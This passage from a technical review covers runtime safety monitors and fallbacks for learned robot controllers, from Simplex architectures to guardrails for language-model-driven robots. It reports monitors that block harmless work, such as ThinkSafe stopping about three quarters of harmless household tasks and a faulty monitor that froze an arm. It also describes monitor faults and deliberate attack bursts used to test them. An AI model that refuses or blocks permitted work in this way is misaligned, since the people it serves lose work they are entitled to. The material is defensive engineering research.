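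Engineers therefore have to choose the *safe states*, those in which the robot can remain, before it starts work. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article for industrial engineers, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) recommends approving these states in advance. Engineers can then test them by withdrawing the robot's authorization at random points and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. In the vial transfer, such a test would soon interrupt the robot at awkward moments, such as when the vial is halfway into the slot.

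### Matching the fallback to the failure

| Fallback | Failure it suits | When it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: brake and keep gripping | Old pose, late command, or workspace limit close, with the arm in free space | The arm is pressing on a person or a fixture |
| Compliant release: reduce stiffness so that contact pushes the arm away | Force limit exceeded during contact | The arm sags onto something below it |
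| Retreat along the path just travelled | A person approaching, or excessive force above the slot | The vial is wedged, or someone has moved behind the arm |
| Simpler controller | Unsafe or missing commands when the task cannot pause | The state is outside the range that engineers verified |
| Retry | Postcondition false, with the vial intact and its position known | The cause of the failure is still there |
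| Replan | A precondition that will stay false, such as an occupied slot | The robot cannot wait safely for a new plan |
| Call a person | Unknown outcome after a second look, broken glass, or contact with someone | The situation gets worse while nobody comes |

One failure often needs several of these responses in sequence. After excessive force at the slot, the arm might give way, retreat two centimetres and hold still while the camera takes another image. The system needs this evidence to choose between a retry, a new plan and a call for help. The arm has to give way within milliseconds, but choosing what to do next can take seconds.

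### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture gives an exact rule for when a verified controller should take over from an unverified one. Its monitor, called the decision module, must make the switch while the verified controller can still keep the system safe. Engineers developed the architecture in the 1990s to try out new control software on running machines.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state this condition formally. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. Let β(s) be the verified controller's action, and U the set of unsafe states. The *recoverable set* R is the largest set of states that satisfies

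R ∩ U = ∅ and s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R.

R therefore contains no unsafe state, and the verified controller never leaves it. The decision module switches to the verified controller whenever the learned controller's action a would leave R:

f(s, a) ∉ R.

If the robot starts in R, it stays there, because at each step either the learned action leads to another state in R or the verified controller acts instead and keeps the robot in R. This holds for any learned controller, including a retrained one, but it depends on an accurate model f and a correct estimate of s. If the next state is uncertain, the test has to cover every possible next state.

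A simulated rover in the work of Phan and colleagues gives a small numerical case. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second, it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, and it must stay 0.2 metres from obstacles. The verified controller first brakes to a stop, which takes v²/3.2 metres from speed v. A further 0.01 metres allows for obstacles that protrude between the sensor beams. The rover can therefore recover if its distance d to the nearest obstacle satisfies

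d ≥ 0.21 + v²/3.2.

The minimum distance is 0.41 metres at top speed and 0.26 at half speed. In each control step of 0.1 seconds, the rover covers 0.08 metres at top speed. If it drives straight at an obstacle, the decisions are:

| Distance now (m) | Distance after another step at top speed (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.50 | Learned controller continues |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | Learned controller continues |
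| 0.42 | 0.34 | Verified controller brakes |

Braking from 0.42 metres stops the rover at 0.22, just outside the margin. If the monitor had tested only the current state, it would have allowed another step, because 0.42 is more than 0.41. The rover would then have stopped at 0.14 metres.

### Switching back and retraining

In the original Simplex design, the unverified controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. Neural Simplex returns control automatically. The rover's learned controller resumes once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which is the 0.41-metre limit plus the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed. Without this extra distance, the two controllers could alternate every few steps. Another method simulates the learned controller for several steps and returns control if none of them would trigger a switch away from it. The choice of method does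 not affect safety, because the decision module still checks every action after the learned controller resumes.

Neural Simplex also retrains the learned controller while the verified one is in control. The learned controller keeps proposing actions, a simulator calculates their results, and any proposal that would leave R receives a large penalty. The verified controller took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs, which gave about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the retrained controller alone from 1,000 starting points. Retraining had reduced the runs with an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8 and increased the runs that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training improved it less. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller in new surroundings.

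The penalties were essential. In a separate test on a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some controllers only on the safe actions that replaced their bad ones. These controllers still proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, whereas controllers penalised for their bad proposals did so in none.

Retraining during operation doesn't weaken the switch, but a failure detector calibrated on the old controller's successful runs needs new calibration runs.

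### When nobody can verify the backup

For many robots, nobody has a verified backup controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof with a check at run time. Each control step works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. A backup controller, also unverified, extends it into a sequence of commands that ends in a state where the robot can stay safe indefinitely.
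3. The decision module simulates the sequence. If it is safe throughout, the module stores it and carries out its first command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

The robot therefore always has a checked sequence of commands to fall back on. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe whatever the two controllers output, if it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module accepts only safe ones. They also prove a form of transparency, which means that the main controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable and the other controller and the decision module find and accept a safe sequence whenever one exists.

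In one simulation, 12 robots had to cross a circle while staying 1.7 units apart. The decision module rejected ten proposed sequences, and every robot reached its target. No two came closer than 1.724 units. In another simulation, a group of F-16s used neural networks designed for two-aircraft encounters as its backup. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. It also intervened less when the networks were already safe. With four aircraft, the networks kept them 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex allowed them within 1,600 feet of each other, which made their routes straighter.

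For the vial arm, a stored sequence might be "finish this small movement, brake gently, keep gripping". The method would suit the carrying phase, where a simulator can predict the arm's motion well. It would be less suitable at the slot, because the simulation depends on contact friction and stiffness, which the laboratory rarely knows accurately.

### Several fallbacks on one robot

A robot with several limits may need a different fallback for each. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) describes a framework that builds robot software from modules, each with its own advanced controller, safe controller and decision module. The programmer writes the switching logic in P, a language for programs that exchange messages, and a compiler turns it into a ROS program.

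In the simplest case study, a simulated drone visits points in a walled area using a route planner that has no information about the walls. The decision module checks the next Δ points on the route. If one is too close to a wall, the safe controller takes the drone back to the middle. Looking two points ahead instead of one keeps the drone farther from the walls.

Another case study uses two delivery robots and three monitors. If a robot's battery is low, it drives to the charger. If its route leaves the permitted area, it skips to its next destination. If both robots are heading for the same place, one waits. These actions can conflict, so the programmers ranked them, with collisions first, the boundary second and the battery last. A robot that waits a long time could therefore run out of power. Shivakumar and colleagues had to combine the monitors by hand, and they report demonstrations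 but no counts of violations or interventions. SOTER on ROS is therefore better evidence that engineers can organise fallbacks this way than that the resulting system is safe.

### Mobile robots in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests show how much the guarantee depends on the model. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) stopped training a path-following controller early so that it would behave badly. On a simulated track with sharp corners, it strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path. With a simple verified controller as backup, the greatest deviation was 0.94 metres, within the limit of 1 metre. Their analysis of about 1.2 million simulated recoveries had predicted at most 0.68 metres, but the track's corners were sharper than any the analysis had covered. The robot stayed within the limit only because there was a margin between the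 predicted deviation and the limit.

That system also waited 12.45 seconds before returning control, because the longest recovery in the analysis took that long. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, replaces the fixed wait with a test of the robot's state.

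The later design also assembles the recoverable set while the robot drives. A sharp bend makes recovery harder, so a set that covered every possible bend would be small, and the backup would take over earlier than necessary on gentle bends. Software therefore calculates a separate set for each narrow range of curvature before deployment. On the road, the decision module estimates which curvatures lie ahead and accepts only states that belong to all the corresponding sets. It can also choose between two backup controllers, one that can recover from more states and one that finishes sooner. The main controller may continue as long as either backup could recover.

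To test this, Jäger and colleagues injected faults that reversed the main controller's steering. In 4,000 idealised simulations, predicting one control step ahead (0.05 seconds) was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. On the physical robot, it was not:

| Prediction ahead (s) | Takeovers by the backup | Violations of the 1 m limit | Greatest deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
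| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 0.50 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

The model used in the proof left out wheel slip and motor delay. Looking farther ahead compensated for these effects, but the researchers found the right distance by experiment, so the proof no longer covers the whole system. There were no violations in 70 takeovers, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about 4% per takeover.

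The system then supervised a neural network that had learned from human driving. In three runs on an urban track, with a 0.6-second prediction horizon, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Apart from some activations at the start and end of the track, the backup took over about once per run, for at most about a second.

### Why manipulation is harder

The Simplex case studies above control rovers, drones, aircraft and a pendulum. Each has a backup that works over a large part of its operating range, such as braking or flying in circles. A robot arm that handles objects has no such general backup, because the safe action changes several times within a few seconds:

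| Phase of the transfer | Reasonable backup | Why it fails in another phase |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching vial A | Brake | At the slot, locked joints keep pressing |
| Carrying the vial | Brake gently and keep gripping | If the gripper has caught a hand, it has to open |
| Vial partly in slot B | Reduce stiffness and stop pushing | In free space, a soft arm may sag with its load |
| Vial seated, gripper still closed | Open and withdraw | In mid-air, opening drops the vial |

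A Simplex design could have one backup per phase, much as the path-following robot has two backups. The decision module would then need a reliable estimate of the phase, because a wrong estimate could trigger the wrong backup. For example, if the module classed a vial caught on the rim as seated, the backup would open the gripper and drop the vial.

Engineers would also need a recoverable set for each backup. The rover's set depends on speed and distance, which sensors can measure. Whether gentle braking saves the vial depends on friction, which the arm may be unable to measure until the vial slips. Engineers can assume the worst plausible friction, but this makes the set smaller. With μ = 0.12 instead of 0.13, friction would support 0.48 newtons in the earlier example, less than the vial's weight, so no braking manoeuvre would be safe. The arm would then need to grip the vial more firmly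 before lifting it, making a firmer grip a precondition for carrying the vial.

### Repairing the plan

Once the arm is in a safe state, the planner still has an unfinished task. If a technician has put another vial in slot B, repeating the transfer won't help, because the plan's assumption about the environment, that slot B would stay empty, is now false.

*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a way to repair a robot's plan automatically. The task has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the robot guarantees these results", and software derives a strategy from it. When a monitor detects a broken assumption, it stops the current skill. The software then widens the assumption to allow the change that just occurred and looks for a new strategy from the present state. If none exists, it searches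 for new skills that would make the task possible, and a motion planner tries to implement them. If the search fails, the program ends and reports the failure to the user.

In a demonstration, a mobile robot had to clear a block off one table before moving a cup between two others. Someone put a stone where the block was supposed to go. Widening the assumption took 0.4 seconds, finding a new skill took 16 seconds, and deriving the new strategy took 1.1 seconds. The robot then put the block where the stone had been. In the same run, it recovered when the full cup was marked as empty halfway through the move.

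This is good evidence that repair is possible, but a motion-capture system supplied all the object positions, and an operator entered on a keyboard whether the cup was full. The new skills were also simple movements that a motion planner could produce. If the vial task needed a new way to grasp a wet cap, a laboratory would probably have to train that skill. The robot must also be able to wait about 17 seconds for the new plan, so the arm needs a stable hold before the search begins.

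Widening an assumption can also hide a problem. If vials repeatedly appear in reserved slots, the planner could keep finding other slots while the laboratory's records become less accurate. The system should therefore log each repair and call a person when the same assumption keeps failing.

### How many retries?

Retrying is quicker than making a new plan, and it works well when failures are random. Suppose each attempt to grasp the vial succeeds 80% of the time, breaks the vial 2% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. Allowing up to three attempts raises the success rate to 97% and the chance of breakage to only 2.4%.

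This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the rack is crooked, the second and third attempts may have almost no chance of success but the same risk of breakage, which is why retry limits like ADF-EA's exist. Changing something between attempts, such as the approach angle or the grip force, also helps, because a learned skill that receives nearly the same image may well repeat the same mistake.

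### Actions that cannot be undone

A fallback cannot undo some actions, such as pouring one liquid into another. In Phan and colleagues' simulated artificial pancreas, the controller can likewise stop delivering insulin but cannot remove an excessive dose. Their verified fallback controller therefore switches the pump off, and a state counts as recoverable only if blood glucose will stay above the danger level with the pump off. The monitor has to block a dose before delivery if it would make the state unrecoverable. A deliberately under-trained controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward.

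The same reasoning gives a stopping rule for pouring. If V is the volume already poured, q the flow rate, δ the delay before the flow stops and r the amount that still runs out afterwards, the arm may continue only while

V + qδ + r ≤ V_max.

If the limit is 5.5 millilitres, the liquid flows at 2 millilitres per second, the robot takes 0.1 seconds to respond and another 0.2 millilitres flows out after that, the monitor has to command the stop at 5.1 millilitres.

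For some actions, such as adding the wrong reagent, even a tiny amount is too much. The preconditions then have to prevent the mistake, for example by requiring a second check of the label just before the pour. If the monitor detects the mistake afterwards, the fallback can only limit the consequences, for example by marking the sample as invalid and keeping it out of later steps. Pouring again to correct the volume could make things worse.

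### Halt for good, or return to the learned skill?

SafeGate, which checks commands before planning and monitors their execution, halts the task permanently after any violation. Halting is most justified when the violation suggests that the system's model of the world is wrong. If the vial has slipped, there may be liquid on the bench that no predicate represents. The learned skill may also fail the same way again if it resumes in the same scene. A person can notice the liquid, find the cause and decide whether the sample is still usable.

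However, a permanent halt also ends the task when the alarm is false, so even a 5% false-alarm rate per step would leave most long procedures unfinished. It also works only if the robot can stay where it is, which it can't when it is balancing the rod or holding a flask over a hotplate.

Returning control automatically avoids these drawbacks. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum controller calculates an instability index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the safe controller can certainly recover. The safe controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control when it falls below 0.1. This works because four measured angles and speeds describe everything that matters, and a recovered pendulum has no hidden damage. An index for the vial arm could indicate a steady arm and low force even when the vial is cracked.

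The rover that Nesti and colleagues tested uses both policies. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the monitor limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1, and lifts these limits automatically when the way is clear. If the obstacle is closer still, the monitor stops the rover, and an operator has to acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the speed limits were enough, and the rover finished the course without stopping.

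The vial arm could follow a similar rule. The learned skill could resume automatically after the monitor had slowed a movement or waited for a newer image, because neither changes the vial or the bench. After excessive force, a new observation might justify one retry if the vial is intact and its position is known. The skill should need someone's approval to resume after a drop, a spill, contact with a person or an outcome that remains unknown, or after a person has withdrawn the robot's permission to act. Gill-Lakhowal points out that withdrawn permission is different from a fault, and that an action can be safe and still be unauthorized.

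## What does enforcement cost the task, and is training for safety an alternative?

A monitor that never lets the arm move fails the transparency requirement, but it gets a perfect score in an experiment that counts only violations. Qin and colleagues found that they had built such a monitor for the simulated system whose four modules, switched by step count, kept losing the goals they had reached.

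### A monitor that stopped the robot

The monitor checked every action a policy proposed for a simulated Franka Panda arm against a speed cap, a box around the workspace, a keep-out zone and a force limit of 20 newtons. Near the edge of the workspace, the monitor removed only the part of a movement that pointed outwards. Near the keep-out zone, it replaced the whole action with zeros.

At first the results looked excellent. Without the monitor, 11.8% of episodes contained an unsafe action. With it, none did, and each decision took 2.3 milliseconds. But the experiment did not record whether the robot completed its tasks. When Qin and colleagues later read the code, they found four faults:

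- The keep-out zone was in the wrong place. It was a 10-centimetre square around the simulator's origin, and the code added a margin of 8 centimetres on every side. The resulting 26-centimetre square lay in the middle of the space that the arm had to cross.
- The monitor never received the arm's position. The program looked it up under a name that the rest of the software never filled in, and used the origin as a default. Since the origin lies inside the keep-out zone, the monitor blocked every action, wherever the arm was.
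- The force limit did not involve force. The code multiplied the size of the commanded movement by 15 and compared the result with 20, which made it a second speed limit. An arm pressing hard against a fixture could pass this check, and an arm moving fast through empty air could fail it.
- On a task with two arms, the monitor checked only the first arm.

Qin and colleagues then supplied the arm's real position, left the other faults in place and deliberately attacked the monitor. They ran 50 episodes with the monitor and 50 without it on each of six tasks. Both sets included bursts of commands to move the arm too fast, drive it towards the nearest workspace boundary or push it sharply downwards.

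| Task | Policy | Violations without → with monitor | Reduction | Task success without → with monitor | Actions replaced by zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Untrained | 7,806 → 0 | 100% | 0% → 0% | 100% |
| Place an object | Untrained | 9,165 → 70 | 99.2% | 0% → 0% | 97.9% |
| Stack two objects | Trained | 10,072 → 0 | 100% | 0% → 0% | 99.8% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | Untrained | 8,469 → 152 | 98.2% | 0% → 0% | 98.0% |
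| Put three objects in bins | Untrained | 8,847 → 0 | 100% | 0% → 0% | 100% |
| Insert a peg with two arms | Trained | 6,099 → 3,973 | 34.9% | 2.0% → 0% | 75.1% |

On the five single-arm tasks, the monitor removed 98 to 100% of the violations and needed less than 0.03 milliseconds per action. Violations fell because the arm hardly moved, as the last column shows. On the two-armed task, most violations remained because the monitor had no information about the second arm.

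The zeros for task success are weak evidence that the monitor kept the robot from acting, and the share of discarded actions is much better evidence. Four of the tasks used untrained policies, which would have failed anyway, and the trained stacking policy never succeeded under attack even without the monitor. Only the two-armed task had any success under attack without the monitor, in one episode out of fifty, so the drop to zero could easily be chance. Three of the six tasks also ran in identical simulated environments, despite their different names. Qin and colleagues have not tested a repaired version of the monitor, so how much a well-configured one would hinder these tasks is still unknown.

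They suggest two assertions, checks that stop the program if a condition is false, which would have caught the paralysing faults:

1. The configured limits allow a trajectory that is known to be good.
2. The state that reaches the monitor is the state that the simulator reports.

For the vial arm, an engineer could replay a recorded good transfer through the monitor, which should not intervene, and compare the monitor's position readings with the motor controller's. Finding the false force limit and the unwatched arm requires testing behaviour that is known to be bad. Pressing each gripper against a force gauge with more force than the contract allows would reveal both.

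### Four measures from the same runs

Qin and colleagues conclude that a claim about a safety mechanism needs evidence that the mechanism acted and evidence that the robot still works. In practice this takes at least four measures, from the same runs. A monitor that blocks everything does well on some of them and very badly on others:

| Measure | What to count | Result for a monitor that blocks everything |
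|---|---|---|
| Violations | Breaches of the limits, detected independently of the monitor | None |
| Task success | Runs that meet the postcondition | 0% |
| False stops | Interventions against acceptable behaviour | One in every acceptable run |
| Delay | Computing time per action, and extra time per completed task | Very little computing time, and no completed tasks to time |

False stops are the hardest to measure, because an intervention changes what happens next. One solution is to have the monitor record when it would intervene, without acting. If the run turns out well, each recorded intervention is a possible false stop, although a run can also end well after a dangerous moment.

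Separate averages for safety and success can also mislead. If half of all runs succeed and half are free of violations, the share that do both could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. An evaluation should therefore report *safe success*, the share of runs that complete the task without a violation.

*RoboSafe* (2025) shows how much the ranking of monitors can depend on the measure. It describes a monitor for household robots controlled by language models, and compares it with earlier ones on hazardous and harmless instructions in a simulator. The figures are averages over three designs of robot agent:

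| Monitor | Hazardous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec, with hand-written rules | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe, in which a model judges every action | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe handled hazards almost as well as RoboSafe, but it prevented the robot from completing about three quarters of the harmless tasks. AgentSpec interfered little with harmless tasks but let most of the hazardous ones through.

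In *RoboSafe*, each action takes 0.15 seconds with the monitor and 0.13 without, which seems a small delay. The 0.15 seconds covers running the checks and carrying out the action, but probably not the time a vision-language model needs to write the checks, which could matter more in practice.

### When a correction leads somewhere unfamiliar

A filter can make a task fail even if every correction is right. A VLA learns from demonstrations, in which the arm usually takes a direct path. If the filter pushes the arm to the left of a rack, the next camera image shows the arm somewhere no demonstrator took it. The VLA's next movement is then less reliable, and further corrections can take the arm even farther from familiar positions. This is a form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those in which the model is used.

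Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a real Franka Panda arm in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. They used two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, with the ellipsoid filter of Hu and colleagues.

Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run, so safe success was zero even where the arm often finished the task. With the filter, the arm never hit the obstacle, but π0.5 completed only 5% of runs on each task, down from 30% and 45% without it. GR00T N1.5 fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task and stayed about the same on the sponge task, so the size of the effect depends on the model and the task.

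One way to limit the shift is to brake without leaving the planned path. The arm then stays in familiar positions, but it can't get around an obstacle that blocks the path. Huang and colleagues instead change the demonstrations. Each policy learns from 200 demonstrations, of which 50 are ordinary ones. The other 150 come from one of three collections:

- *ordinary*: more direct paths, with obstacles present but not in the way;
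- *varied*: curved paths and paths offset to the left or right, with no obstacle in the way;
- *avoidance*: paths above or to either side of an obstacle that blocks the direct route.

The varied and avoidance demonstrations teach the policy how to finish the task from places the filter may push the robot to. The filter remains responsible for preventing collisions.

| Model and task | Success without filter, all with collisions | Safe success with filter: ordinary | Varied | Avoidance |
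|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the differences between varied and avoidance demonstrations may be due to chance. The advantage of both over ordinary demonstrations is much larger and appears in every row. All the policies learned from the same number of demonstrations, so the variety of paths is the likely cause.

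A short proof explains why variety should help. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, p_ν the distribution in the new ones, and p_S the distribution the robot meets when the filter is on. If a fraction β of the data is new, the training distribution is

p = (1 − β)p₀ + βp_ν.

Huang and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions as TV(q, r) = ∫|q(s) − r(s)| ds. They prove that, for any β above zero,

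TV(p_ν, p_S) < TV(p₀, p_S) ⇒ TV(p, p_S) < TV(p₀, p_S).

Adding the new demonstrations therefore brings the training data closer to filtered operation if they resemble it more closely than the ordinary ones do. Suppose every state is on the direct path, to its left or to its right. The ordinary demonstrations are all on the direct path. The new ones are split 20%, 40% and 40% across the three regions, and the filtered robot spends 20%, 50% and 30% of its time in them. The distance from the ordinary data to filtered operation is then 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.6. With β = 0.75, the mixture is 40%, 30% and 30%, and the distance falls to 0.4.

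The proof assumes that the new demonstrations are closer to filtered operation, which nobody can check before deployment. It also treats p_S as fixed, although retraining the policy changes where the robot goes. A policy can also still fail in states its training data cover. Support for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

Some of those experiments suggest that the remedy could require fairly few extra demonstrations. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still reached 50 to 60% safe success on the sponge task, compared with 5% for ordinary data. The benefit also carried over between tasks. Combining 100 avoidance demonstrations from the sponge task with 100 ordinary ones from the drawer task gave 65% safe success on the drawer, again compared with 5%. A laboratory might therefore not need to record detours for every skill, although two tabletop tasks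 are too few to be sure, and neither involved anything as delicate as lowering a vial into a slot.

### Training the limits into the policy

If corrections cause trouble, it is natural to ask for a policy that seldom needs correcting. SafeVLA, the best-known attempt, exposes a VLA to many unsafe and nearly unsafe situations and trains it by reinforcement learning with a limit on cost. The usual formulation is a *constrained Markov decision process*. If r_t is the reward at step t and c_t the safety cost, training looks for the policy that achieves

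maximum E[Σ r_t] subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d,

where E is the average over runs and d is the permitted average cost. Training algorithms commonly turn the limit into a penalty and maximise

E[Σ r_t] − λ(E[Σ c_t] − d).

The weight λ rises while the average cost is above d and falls when it is below.

Suppose a transfer has a cost of 1 if its force exceeds 15 newtons at any point and 0 otherwise, and d is 0.01. The trained policy is then allowed to exceed the force limit in one transfer out of a hundred on average. Training can aim for such a rate, which a monitor of single runs cannot enforce. But meeting the average does not stop an individual transfer that is about to crack a vial. Hu and colleagues raise this objection to SafeVLA, pointing out that it treats safety as a soft objective and has no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary during operation.

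Researchers who favour training have noticed the same weakness. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), penalties on average cost often leave some violations or make the policy too cautious. It proposes training with *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method for calculating from which states a system can stay safe. If ℓ(s) is the safety margin in state s, the value of a starting state is

V(s₀) = max_π min_t ℓ(s_t),

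the smallest margin over the whole run under the best possible policy π. A state with a negative value is one from which no policy can avoid a violation. ShieldVLA trains a network to estimate this value from camera images. Where the estimate indicates safety, the VLA trains to complete the task, and near the boundary it trains to recover. Since camera images don't come with safety costs attached, a vision-language model scores them against a written rubric.

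Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, ShieldVLA's total safety cost was 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. Training for safety therefore need not reduce task performance. But some safety cost remained, and the safe region is a learned estimate, so the average improvement does not guarantee that any particular run will be safe.

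The best argument for training is that it can change the whole plan. *SafeDojo* (2026) notes that interventions during operation don't teach the VLA the long-term consequences of its actions. It therefore trains the VLA with a *world model*, a network that predicts future video from proposed actions, and uses the predictions to estimate safety costs. The policy can make many of its mistakes in predicted video instead of on real glassware. A policy trained this way might learn to carry the vial around a crowded part of the bench from the start, whereas a collision filter would intervene only once the arm was close to a rack.

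Training may also cover hazards that are hard to specify in a contract. A person can often see that a movement looks careless without being able to give a limit in newtons or metres, and a model that scores images might learn some of that judgement. But the scores can be wrong, and the policy will then learn the wrong behaviour.

### The case for separate guardrails

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the opposing view in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that training improves typical behaviour but cannot replace a check that every command has to pass. Without such a check, if a trained policy meets a hazard it has not learned to handle, its output goes straight to the motors.

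The argument for runtime enforcement is strongest for rare accidents. If a vial breaks once in ten thousand transfers, a data set of a few thousand transfers will probably contain no example for the policy to learn from, but a monitor can enforce a force limit without any examples. When requirements change, an engineer can also lower the monitor's limit from 15 newtons to 12 without retraining the policy and risking other changes in its behavior.

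Kim and colleagues say the monitor should share no parameters or training objectives with the policy, and should consist of specialised parts that engineers can test and replace individually. One part, the decision gate, screens plans for inappropriate actions. Another, the action gate, corrects movements that break physical limits. A collision filter cannot recognise that handing someone a knife blade first is dangerous; a language model can, but it is too slow to prevent a collision.

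A robot with several gates can become overcautious if each gate applies its strictest rule. In the paper's example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child comes near its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects and children might cancel the plan and leave the robot holding the pan. It would be better for the decision gate to check whether the action gate can keep a larger distance, such as 1 metre instead of 0.3. If it can, the robot slows down, takes another route and puts the pan down farther away. This is a thought experiment, and the paper as a whole relies on such cases and other people's work rather than new measurements.

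The experiments of Huang and colleagues give some direct evidence. They switched the filter off and ran the sponge task with the π0.5 policies that had learned from varied or avoidance demonstrations:

| Obstacle | Runs without collision, varied | Avoidance | Either, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | 80% | 65% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar | 50% | 35% | 100% |

The demonstrations had taught the policies something about avoiding the obstacle, since a policy with ordinary demonstrations hit it every time. But that ability weakened when the obstacle was unfamiliar, as one would expect from the argument for separate guardrails. The result does not show whether SafeVLA or ShieldVLA would weaken in the same way, because the policies tested here only imitated demonstrations, with no penalty for collisions. A fair test would put a VLA with safety training in front of unfamiliar obstacles,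 with and without a filter, and compare task success as well as collisions.

There is little independent evidence to fill this gap. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on robot manipulation up to April 2026 and found limited evidence for safety methods that work inside the policy, and weak formal support for any method in long tasks with a lot of physical contact. The survey predates both ShieldVLA and Intervention-Robust VLA. Still, the weak support in contact-heavy tasks applies to monitors as much as to training, and it matters here because placing a vial in a slot is a contact task.

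The two sides disagree less about what to build than the word "necessary" suggests, since the position paper presents guardrails as a complement to retraining and expresses the hope that policies will learn to stop proposing actions that the gates reject. They mainly disagree about whether a policy can ever be reliable enough to run without a separate check. On present evidence it can't, at least where a limit is easy to state and measure. For the vial arm, a monitor should therefore enforce the force and workspace limits, while training is more useful for choices the contract leaves open, such as the route.

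### Combining learning and enforcement

Designers can combine enforcement with training for safety in at least three ways. One is Intervention-Robust VLA, which prepares the policy for corrections without teaching it the limits. Another is Neural Simplex, in which a verified controller takes over from a learned one. It goes further than Intervention-Robust VLA by penalising the learned controller for actions the monitor rejected. Both keep the monitor in place after training.

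RoboSafe puts the learning inside the monitor and does not retrain the robot's agent. Before each action, a vision-language model looks up similar situations in a memory of past cases, which starts with eight examples. It then writes predicates for the current situation, such as a test that the robot is not holding a knife, fork or hammer. A Python interpreter runs the predicates and blocks the action if any detects a risk.

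Some hazards come from a sequence of actions, and the monitor checks for three kinds of rule about order:

- *prerequisite*: one action must come before another, such as taking the fork out of the microwave before switching it on;
- *obligation*: one action must follow another within a set number of steps, such as switching the stove off after switching it on;
- *adjacency*: one action must follow another immediately.

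If the robot is about to break such a rule, the monitor inserts the missing action and then lets the original plan continue, much like an edit automaton. With the monitor, the robot safely completed 32% of long tasks that had rules of this kind, compared with 8% without a monitor and 4% with ThinkSafe, which often blocked harmless steps.

Because code carries out the checks, an engineer can read why RoboSafe blocked an action. The choice of predicates still depends on a model, and its mistakes can persist in memory because RoboSafe stores new predicates that run without errors, even if they test for the wrong thing. RoboSafe also works with whole actions such as "turn on the microwave", so it could not replace a force limit. The only tests on a real arm were two demonstrations, in which RoboSafe stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block on a figure lying below.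 These demonstrations don't measure how often RoboSafe misses hazards or stops safe actions.

### Releasing a retrained skill

Training a policy always produces a new version of the skill, which may be worse than the old one. A laboratory can also enforce a standard by testing each candidate version before it runs on the robot. Qin and colleagues compared three release rules on their two-armed insertion task. They did four training runs for each rule and spoiled three candidates in each run by adding random noise to the weights.

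The gate runs the candidate and the current version for 30 episodes each and accepts the candidate if its average reward is no more than 10% below the current version's. The rollback rule instead releases every candidate, then restores the previous version if the reward drops more than 15% below its recent level.

| Release rule | What happened to the 12 spoiled versions | Average drop in reward when one arrived | Cost |
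|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | All released | 14.5% | No protection |
| Gate | All blocked | None | 22.5% of unaltered candidates rejected, and 60 test episodes per candidate |
| Rollback | All released, 9 reversed | 17.6% | The robot uses each bad version before the system reacts |

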